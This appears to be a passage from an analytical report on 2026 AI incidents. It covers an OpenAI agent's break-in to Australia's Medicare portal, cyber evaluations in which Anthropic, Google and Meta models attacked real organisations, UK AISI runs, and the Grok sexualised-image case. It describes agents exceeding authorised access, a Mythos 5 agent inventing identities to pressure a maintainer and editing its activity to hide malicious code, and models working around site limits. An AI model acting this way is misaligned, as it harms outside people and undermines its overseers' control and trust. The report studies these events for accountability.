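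Kwon called the breach by his company's model "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that the portal's security was weak. If an agent with a research task could get in without much difficulty, a criminal might have done so too, though there is no public evidence that anyone else did.

The portal's weak security does not excuse OpenAI. But better monitoring at either organisation could have revealed the breach in June, and the government would not have had to wait for an email to learn of it.

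### The complaint to Altman and the Sydney hearing

Albanese complained directly to Altman. He said he had conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" about the incident and his own disappointment at the delay. In public, he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that its method of notification was unacceptable. OpenAI published an apology on 29 September.

On 6 October Kwon appeared in Sydney before a parliamentary committee inquiring into AI. Its chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable", which Kwon did not contest. He said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected organisations much sooner, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also accepted that OpenAI should use all the right channels to tell several parts of a government about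 an incident.

Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, because it reported something it could probably have kept quiet, but it is also the best argument for a legal duty to report. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome such a duty and acknowledged that the decision to notify was currently theirs.

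Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites from agents. The advice is sound, but it came from the company whose agent had just broken into one of those websites. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company knew of no incidents involving its agents and Australian government websites.

### Whether OpenAI broke the law

When he announced the breach, Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences". A taskforce would advise whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. It would also consider changes to the law. Marles was more careful and said the government was still working out whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law. Government sources told the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that this seemed unlikely.

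Chiodo thought governments should enforce the laws they already had, including those against unauthorised computer access, before writing new ones. Several Australian AI experts also called for a prosecution.

These laws are difficult to apply because they assume that a person gained the access. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to gain unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had told an agent to research medical spending, and the company says it learned of the break-in weeks later. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to identify someone with the necessary intent. Burke seemed to have this gap in mind when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

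In early November, the police said in reply to a question from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, that they had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation and saw "no identified need for further law enforcement action at this stage". A few days later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Albanese did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

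Head Topics states that the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law, but the public evidence does not establish this. No court has considered the question, and the government has published no legal advice. The police statement shows only that nobody had formally reported a crime, so the government had apparently either decided against a referral or not yet made one.

### The rapid review

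The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a "rapid review" of the incident. According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, the review was to determine whether Australia's laws, lines of responsibility and ways of sharing information were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI, and to advise on what AI companies should have to report and how to strengthen government networks.

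The review therefore mostly examined the government's own readiness, not why OpenAI's agent broke in. Services Australia, which had missed the breach, was one of the agencies that helped review the response to it.

On 10 November Albanese published 18 recommendations and said the government accepted all of them. He did not publish the report itself, suggesting national security was the reason. Marles said the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place". His claim is difficult to reconcile with a break-in that nobody in the government noticed, and readers cannot check it without the report.

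The recommendations are more tentative than some headlines suggested. One asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date.

Another recommendation is to explore legal protection for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. It would be modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that organisations share about a cyber attack. This is sensible, because a company has a reason to stay silent if it expects its report to be used as evidence against it. But if the protection is too broad, a company could escape penalties for poor controls by reporting an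 incident quickly.

The review also recommended considering criminal penalties for serious failures to follow regulations and a separate "failure to prevent" offence. The offence would apply if an AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would not need to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in.

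Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the June breach would have fallen under the new laws, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report. That would depend on the laws' wording. Running an agent on the open web without the usual safeguards and failing to notice a break-in for weeks would be good evidence that a company had not taken reasonable steps. Harm would be harder to prove, since the government calls the direct effects minor.

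### The law planned for 2027

Albanese went further than the recommendations. He promised mandatory safety and security rules and an AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". Companies could face penalties if they broke the rules, refused independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute or failed to notify the government rapidly of cyber incidents.

The government is also considering whether to require companies to maintain security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks from their models, and publish their safety frameworks. Such rules would have addressed both of OpenAI's failures in the Medicare case, which were the weak limits on the agent and the late notification. Their effect would depend on details the government has not settled, including how many days a company would have to report.

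ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a response to the breach, although Albanese had committed to a wider plan for national standards for AI companies and data centres in July, two months before he knew of the breach. The breach gave him a strong example and made the questions of reporting and criminal liability more urgent.

The timetable seems to have slipped. In late September, the ABC reported that the government intended to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. By November, the government planned to announce further details by the end of 2026 and introduce the bill in 2027.

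Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines will be enough against such wealthy companies and wants their leaders to face criminal liability. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find people able to test advanced models and investigate incidents. The society has an interest in more jobs for its members, but its question is a good one, because Services Australia missed a breach of its own portal in June and the new regulator will have to judge far more complicated systems.

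### A dispute with a company

The breach caused open friction between the Australian government and OpenAI. Albanese complained to Altman, and Australian MPs questioned OpenAI's executive. On the available evidence, the breach did not become a dispute between Australia and the United States. Reuters, Information Age and The Straits Times report no Australian protest to the US government and no US government intervention on OpenAI's behalf, though officials may have discussed the breach in private.

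Reuters wrote in September that the breach added to tensions between Australia and the largest US-owned technology companies. It also mentioned criticism from Washington, but this was about Australia's earlier social media rules, including its ban on accounts for children under 16. In November, Reuters again described friction with US technology companies and cited Australia's refusal to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from its copyright laws for training models as another cause.

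Albanese did use the breach in diplomacy, but to appeal for common rules rather than to accuse the United States. On 21 September he joined more than 20 other countries in a call, initiated by the leaders of Finland and Norway, for control of the most advanced AI models. Three days later he told the UN General Assembly that the breach was unacceptable and showed the need for standards.

The government also has reasons to limit its dispute with OpenAI. It wants AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it believes this would give it more "access and influence" with them. Marles said one of the review's central recommendations was to engage with the companies that develop the most advanced models.

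Washington could still object to the planned law, as it did to the social media rules, especially if the first company to face a large penalty is American.

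## Safety tests that reached real organisations at Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal although nobody had told it to attack anything. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached the systems of real organisations in 2026, but during cyber evaluations in which testers had told them to attack targets that were supposed to be imaginary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in July after deliberately giving its agents internet access.

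### An invented target and a live connection

In many cyber evaluations, the model has to retrieve a hidden flag, as in OpenAI's ExploitGym test, but the flag is in a small network that the tester has built for a made-up company. The model can damage this network without harming anyone, because nobody depends on it.

A test can reach a real organisation if its network is connected to the internet. Suppose the target is a made-up dental practice and the server the tester set up for it fails to start. A model that cannot find the server may search more widely and find a real dental practice with the same name. It is still under instructions to attack, and its methods work just as well on the real practice.

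Testers make these exercises realistic because success against an obviously fake network would be weak evidence about real ones. To the model, a genuine login page can therefore look like a good imitation. If the tester has also told the model that it has no internet access, this implies that anything it reaches is part of the exercise.

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox to enter Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open by mistake.

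### Four break-ins by Anthropic's models

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes break-ins at three organisations. On 9 September, the company disclosed a fourth case and corrected parts of its first account.

All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a firm that runs security evaluations for AI developers. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but they did not specify which systems it could attack. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

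Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage that Anthropic had identified by July. In four runs it attacked the same real company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional company in the test. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's July post does not mention any deletion, but in September Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

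Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry where most programmers get Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security software removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude had no information about the company beforehand, but the package sent Claude some of the company's credentials, which Claude used to get into a database.

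An internal research model failed to reach the target in its exercise, then scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It later identified the application as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

The fourth case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), which summarises a SecurityWeek article, reports that the model gained administrator access, altered settings and read personal information. These details are second-hand, but Anthropic confirms the break-in. It also writes that the model attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task, so the lack of a working way to stop may have contributed to the attack.

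### How Anthropic and the affected organisations found out

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified three incidents on the Friday and notified Irregular and the three organisations on the Monday. OpenAI, by comparison, waited 29 days to tell Services Australia.

The three break-ins were much older, the earliest dating from April. Anthropic had not noticed any of them at the time, and neither had the two organisations it had reached by 30 July. It was still trying to contact the third then, but by September it had notified everyone affected.

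The first search used AI agents to find suspicious cases among 141,006 test runs, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found those, including the January case, in August while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate OpenAI's agents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else of similar severity.

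The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic missed another serious break-in. But Anthropic used a Claude model to look for misconduct by Claude models, and the US guidance recommends cross-checking with models from a different family. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

### Irregular's tests for Google and Meta

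Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's models reached three real companies, in May 2026, and Meta's reached one. The number of companies is a poor guide to the harm, because Anthropic's models downloaded user data and deleted records at one organisation, while at another the model stopped after breaking into only one application.

Developers have good reasons to use an outside firm. Anthropic, for example, values Irregular's varied tests and independent view of Anthropic's models. But a firm that works for several developers can repeat one mistake in all their tests, and the firm and the developer may each assume that the other has checked the internet connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open until Anthropic's review in July.

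Anthropic accepts that either organisation could have caught the error by checking the connection before the tests or watching the logs during them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also admits that it had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It has since set stricter rules for outside testers. Irregular built the environment, but Anthropic supplied an unreleased model without its usual filters, so Anthropic had at least as much reason as Irregular to check which systems the model could reach.

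### The UK tests with internet access switched on

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber requests, as OpenAI had done in its own tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

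In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Scientific American notes that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

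Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

AISI learned of the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had dealt with. It also contacted other affected people and organisations.

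AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. For example, a member of the public who was suspicious of the malicious code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI also acknowledges that in several cases only the vigilance of individuals prevented a worse outcome. The maintainer and others had to spend time dealing with people an agent had invented, a small burden that the finding of no harm does not count.

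### Why these figures are not a failure rate for public products

Agents went beyond AISI's test in about 8 per cent of its runs. In Anthropic's July figures, agents went beyond the test in six of 141,006 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. Both sets of tests included Mythos 5, yet AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times higher, which shows that such a rate depends heavily on the choice of tests.

Anthropic's total counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It does not measure how often Claude found an open connection, or how often it also had trouble reaching its intended target. Among runs where both happened, break-ins might be far more common than one in 23,500. The search also missed the January case.

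AISI's total combines models that behaved very differently. Of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, nine were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (about 21 per cent) and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 per cent). AISI found none in the 44 runs with the other five models. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents used material an earlier agent had left on GitHub. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

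Neither set of tests resembles ordinary use. A customer planning a holiday with a public chatbot does not tell it to break into a computer, switch off its filters or leave it to work alone for ten hours or more, as Anthropic's testers did in the runs that led to break-ins. To estimate a public product's failure rate, researchers would need to test it with its normal safeguards on a representative sample of customer requests. The tests do show that the behaviour is possible, which is what AISI claims for them.

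### Configuration error, or a model that should have stopped

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. People had told the models that there was no internet, and the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration, not to a model deciding to break out.

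No Claude model had to break out, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. How a model should behave once it sees signs that its target is real is a separate question. By September Anthropic had changed its mind on that question, and blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It also regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

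Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise and almost never checked. When researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have stopped it, so some of the fault may lie with the people who wrote them.

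The evidence against Mythos 5 is stronger. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It went to great lengths to publish the package, even looking for money to pay for a phone number it needed to register an email address. Anthropic says a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise.

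Anthropic then changed the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and reran it from several points in the transcript. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same pieces of evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Because the copies had the same abilities, this suggests that working on the task had distorted the model's judgement.

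The internal research model did stop its attack, and in July Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers reran that model, it continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The test therefore cannot show how often they would attack a real target.

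AISI's runs are further evidence that configuration errors alone do not explain the incidents, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI did make other mistakes. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the test, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. But in other runs an agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still acted against outsiders. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

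The configuration error explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why it kept attacking them. Mythos 5 would not stop without something close to proof that its targets were real. Reasonable doubt that they were simulated should have been enough for it to stop at once and check afterwards.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models. Its September conclusions are more credible than its July ones because they are less flattering and rest on experiments as well as the models' written reasoning. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of the most worrying case.

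### Milder cases outside hacking tests

Anthropic argued in September that the behaviour in the four incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, disclosed milder cases, some of which happened without any such instruction. Models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted data, and got around limits in their own tool for fetching web pages.

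Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation after the university's public tool returned an error. It also reports that Mythos 5 obtained public data that a state agency normally charges for while helping an Anthropic researcher with internal work. In most of the cases, a model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic rates them as much less serious than the four break-ins and says they had minimal impact. The comparison seems fair, but the cases also suggest that a model can overstep a limit without being told to attack.

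One case involved a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description in the area", although the page described no suspect. The model had been instructed not to log in or share personal information, but it had not been told not to submit forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude making up example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

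The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police the following week. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

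Some of the other cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, whose new Super Intelligence Force described the activity as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". This description is much harsher than Anthropic's "minimal real-world impact", but the two are compatible, since police would object to receiving a false witness statement from an AI even if it did no damage.

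## Grok's image and text outputs and the governments that acted against it

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused an international dispute through its public replies to users on Musk's social network X, without entering anyone else's systems. In late 2025 and early 2026, it published a claim associated with Holocaust denial and, at users' request, a vast number of sexualised images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, European regulators and prosecutors investigated, and the US Justice Department reportedly refused to help French investigators.

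Users asked for the images, so this was misuse rather than Grok acting without instructions. The limit on what Grok may publish failed. On X, a short written request could get Grok to both make a fake nude photo and post it, whereas someone using ordinary editing software must make the image and then find somewhere to post it.

### A post about Auschwitz

In a widely shared French post, Grok wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", not for mass murder. Holocaust denial is a crime in France (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk*). In later posts, Grok wrote that the first post was wrong and had been deleted, and cited the evidence that Zyklon B killed more than a million people in the gas chambers. Paris prosecutors investigated in November 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation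 into Elon Musk's X*).

The correction is weak evidence that xAI had fixed anything, because a model's answers vary. False history is also hard to filter, because an accurate lesson about Auschwitz uses many of the same words as Holocaust denial. Filtering it requires checking whether the claim is true.

### Which limits Grok had, and when

The surge in sexualised images started on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok could no longer "edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

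Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok's guardrails were removed or never built, in the name of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Experts consulted by the French prosecutors believe that safeguards could have prevented the images, according to Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X*.

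xAI, for its part, has sued a user whom it accuses of getting around Grok's guardrails to make illegal images, as Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reported in July. The lawsuit implies that Grok had some guardrails when that user made the images. It does not show that they were adequate in early January, when simple requests were enough to produce sexualised images in bulk.

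Hendrix reports that later investigations found gaps in the January restrictions. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported tests in which Grok had still produced sexualised images of people even when users stated that the subjects had not consented. The article does not date the tests, so they are better evidence that the January restrictions were incomplete than that the problem continued into October.

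The failure is still revealing because a prompt that mentions the subject's refusal states the most important fact explicitly, even though a filter may have difficulty recognising a real person or a disguised request.

### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated and published about three million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute. The Decoder, citing the New York Times and CCDH, reports at least 1.8 million in nine days. The two figures are compatible because the lower one counts only images of women and covers a shorter period.

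Vergnolle cites CCDH's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This would be less than 1 per cent of the three million, but it is the most serious part of the case because such images are illegal in Britain and the EU whether or not they are photographs.

A smaller study by the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53 per cent of the images of people showed them in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. About 2 per cent appeared to be 18 or younger. This is a fairly rough measure of how many were minors, because the ages are estimates from Google's Gemini model and the category includes 18-year-olds.

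These totals agree closely enough to establish that Grok was producing sexualised images on a huge scale, but none of them is a count of crimes. Libnanews' *Grok* notes that nobody has classified each of the three million images under criminal law. A bikini picture that its subject finds humiliating may be lawful in one country and illegal in another.

### Blocks in Asia and an investigation in Britain

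Authorities in Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely, according to Tech Newsday's *French prosecutors raid X offices as Grok investigation widens*. A block can take effect before a regulator has worked out which duty a company broke. But it also stops every harmless use of the chatbot, and it doesn't remove images that people have already saved or shared elsewhere.

Britain acted more slowly. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting British users. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act (Ofcom, 2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove online child abuse images, had already said that Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children (PoliticsHome, *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery*).

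Under the Act, a platform's compliance depends on the precautions it takes. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service, took appropriate steps to keep such content from users, and removed it quickly once it knew about it. Deleting every reported image would therefore not be enough to comply, though the Act does not require X to stop every illegal image from getting through.

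In a February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could investigate images shared on X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes in a private conversation without searching the web, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service.

Other laws cover part of the gap. Since 6 February, it has been illegal in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one to be created. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is investigating X and xAI. Its inquiry covers how Grok was developed and is used, including whether the companies had appropriate safeguards against harmful images made from personal data.

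Ofcom had reached no decision on X by mid-October. It found that some accounts without verified ages could view pornography on X, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom wrote that the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), to concentrate on illegal content, it then set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful material and made no findings on them.

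Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. Before fining X, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

### The European Commission's case

In early January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment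 before adding Grok's features.

This case resembles the British one, but it may depend on whether Grok is part of X. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports did not assess Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X might argue that a chatbot made by another company belongs in that company's assessments. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical ties between X and Grok and concludes that each version of Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess.

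Her conclusion fits the facts of January well, because the Grok account was posting on X. It is less obvious for someone using Grok without X. But if the Commission let a platform choose what to report on, the platform could leave out its riskiest feature by putting it in a different company.

In early December the Commission had still not decided the case. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

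An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, took effect that month. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if authorities do not enforce the existing ones. Her doubt seems reasonable in the case of X, since the Digital Services Act (DSA) already required it to assess risks. But the DSA duties she examined apply to very large platforms, so they would not cover a small website that sells fake nudes.

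### The criminal investigation in France

The French case could affect Musk personally. Prosecutors began investigating X in January 2025 after complaints about its algorithm, and expanded the investigation to sexualised images a year later. They allege that Grok let users create such images of minors and of victims of the fire in Crans-Montana, a Swiss ski resort.

On 3 February, police searched X's Paris offices. Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, as the Associated Press's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026) and Hendrix report. X called the allegations baseless and the search "staged". Musk did not attend his interview, according to Turki's *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (2026).

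The Paris public prosecutor, Beccuau (2026), announced on 7 May that her office had asked investigating judges to take over the investigation into Musk and X. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the office wants the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In French law, this step makes someone a formal suspect, but it is neither a conviction nor a decision to hold a trial. If they fail to appear, a judge can issue a warrant with the same effect.

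*Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported in late August that Johanna Brousse, head of the office's cybercrime section, was calling in a forthcoming book for the same step against Musk. A prosecutor's book about an open case may make it easier for Musk to claim that the case is political, whatever the quality of the evidence.

In March, prosecutors told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that someone may have deliberately orchestrated the Grok controversy to raise the value of X and xAI. They pointed to X's loss of momentum and to a stock market listing planned for June, after xAI's merger with Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The suspicion is based largely on timing. An executive could welcome the attention a scandal brings without having planned it, so the theory would need support from internal messages or similar evidence.

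### The refusal from Washington

The US Justice Department refused to help France investigate X. In an April letter, reported by the Wall Street Journal and summarised by Petrequin, its Office of International Affairs accused France of misusing its justice system to interfere with an American business. The office called the case "a politically charged criminal proceeding" aimed at regulating a social media platform through prosecution. Musk welcomed the news, writing "This needs to stop" on X.

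One government officially opposed another's investigation, which made this friction between states, unlike Australia's dispute with OpenAI. The public knows of the letter through the newspaper's report, and the French authorities did not respond to requests for comment. But the quoted passages are specific, and Musk's reaction suggests that he considered the report accurate.

The refusal matters because investigators usually need the other country's help to obtain evidence or question witnesses there. The case can still continue, since French judges can use what the police seized in Paris, and prosecutors had said before the interviews that Musk's absence would not stop them.

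Washington also opposes the EU's rules. Vergnolle writes that European regulators face "intense pressure" from the US administration to enforce the DSA less strictly, and she treats the Grok case as a test of whether they will resist. She is describing pressure over the whole law, so her account is not evidence that US officials defended the sexualised images or asked the Commission to drop the Grok case.

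### Free speech and American companies

Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech. Ofcom replied that it is "not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. It added that the Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and does not require X to hide anything from users elsewhere.

Ofcom's answer is good but incomplete, because a platform that could lose a tenth of its revenue has a reason to remove lawful posts too, even if no official names them. For example, X's rule of 14 January protects people who never agreed to appear in a bikini picture, but read literally, it would also stop Musk from making the bikini picture of himself. AI Forensics identified more than 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them political, and some edited pictures of politicians may be satire that many democracies would protect.

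The objection is much weaker against action on child abuse images or fake nudes of private individuals. Such images are illegal because they harm the person shown, not because they express an opinion. Holocaust denial is a harder case across borders, since France punishes it and the US Constitution generally protects it. Blocking a whole platform would also silence users who had done nothing wrong. Ofcom acknowledges this and says the law sets a high bar for blocking orders.

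Rules for large platforms affect American companies most because most of the largest platforms are American. This gives some basis to the complaint that Europe singles them out, but the EU has also fined a Chinese-owned shopping platform, Temu. Temu's €200 million fine in May 2026, reported in The Paypers' *EC finds Temu in preliminary DSA breach*, was larger than the €120 million X had to pay in December 2025. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports that these were the only two companies fined under the DSA so far.

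Ofcom had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms by January. The Paris cybercrime unit has also pursued TikTok, the French-language website Coco and Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram. These cases are hard to explain as a campaign against American firms, though they do not prove that the authorities have treated X fairly.

In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate civil lawsuits on 23 November against SpaceX, X and the entities that develop Grok. They allege that the companies presented Grok as safe while it generated and spread sexualised images of people without their consent, including minors. By arguing under consumer protection law, they partly avoid the dispute over speech, because their case concerns what the companies promised the public as well as what users posted. SpaceX's AI division replied that sexual content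 involving minors had no place on X or Grok, and condemned explicit images made without consent. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### What Grok added to older quarrels

The transatlantic dispute over X predates the sexualised images. The Commission opened its first DSA proceedings against X in December 2023. The fine of December 2025 was for misleading verification badges, poor advertising transparency and limits on researchers' access to data. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct DSA violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Commission had made no finding on Grok's images, so the plan concerns the older dispute, in which X was at least partly cooperating.

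The same applies to much of the French case. In July 2025, about six months before the surge in images, X called the case politically motivated and complained that investigators wanted access to its recommendation algorithm and to real-time data on users' posts. Beccuau lists nine alleged offences, naming Grok in one, the denial of crimes against humanity. Another covers sexual content made by an algorithm without the subject's consent. A third, complicity in spreading child abuse images, may cover both Grok's output and other material on X. The remaining six, which include unlawful data collection and breach of the secrecy of correspondence, do not obviously depend on anything Grok produced.

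Grok directly caused Ofcom's investigation, the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, and the Commission's new proceedings, and it made the French case more serious. But in the quoted parts of its letter, the Justice Department objects to France regulating a platform through criminal law and does not mention Grok. An effective filter on sexual images might have prevented several investigations into X, but the Justice Department would probably still have objected to the French one.

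## The November 2026 outages that were blamed on AI

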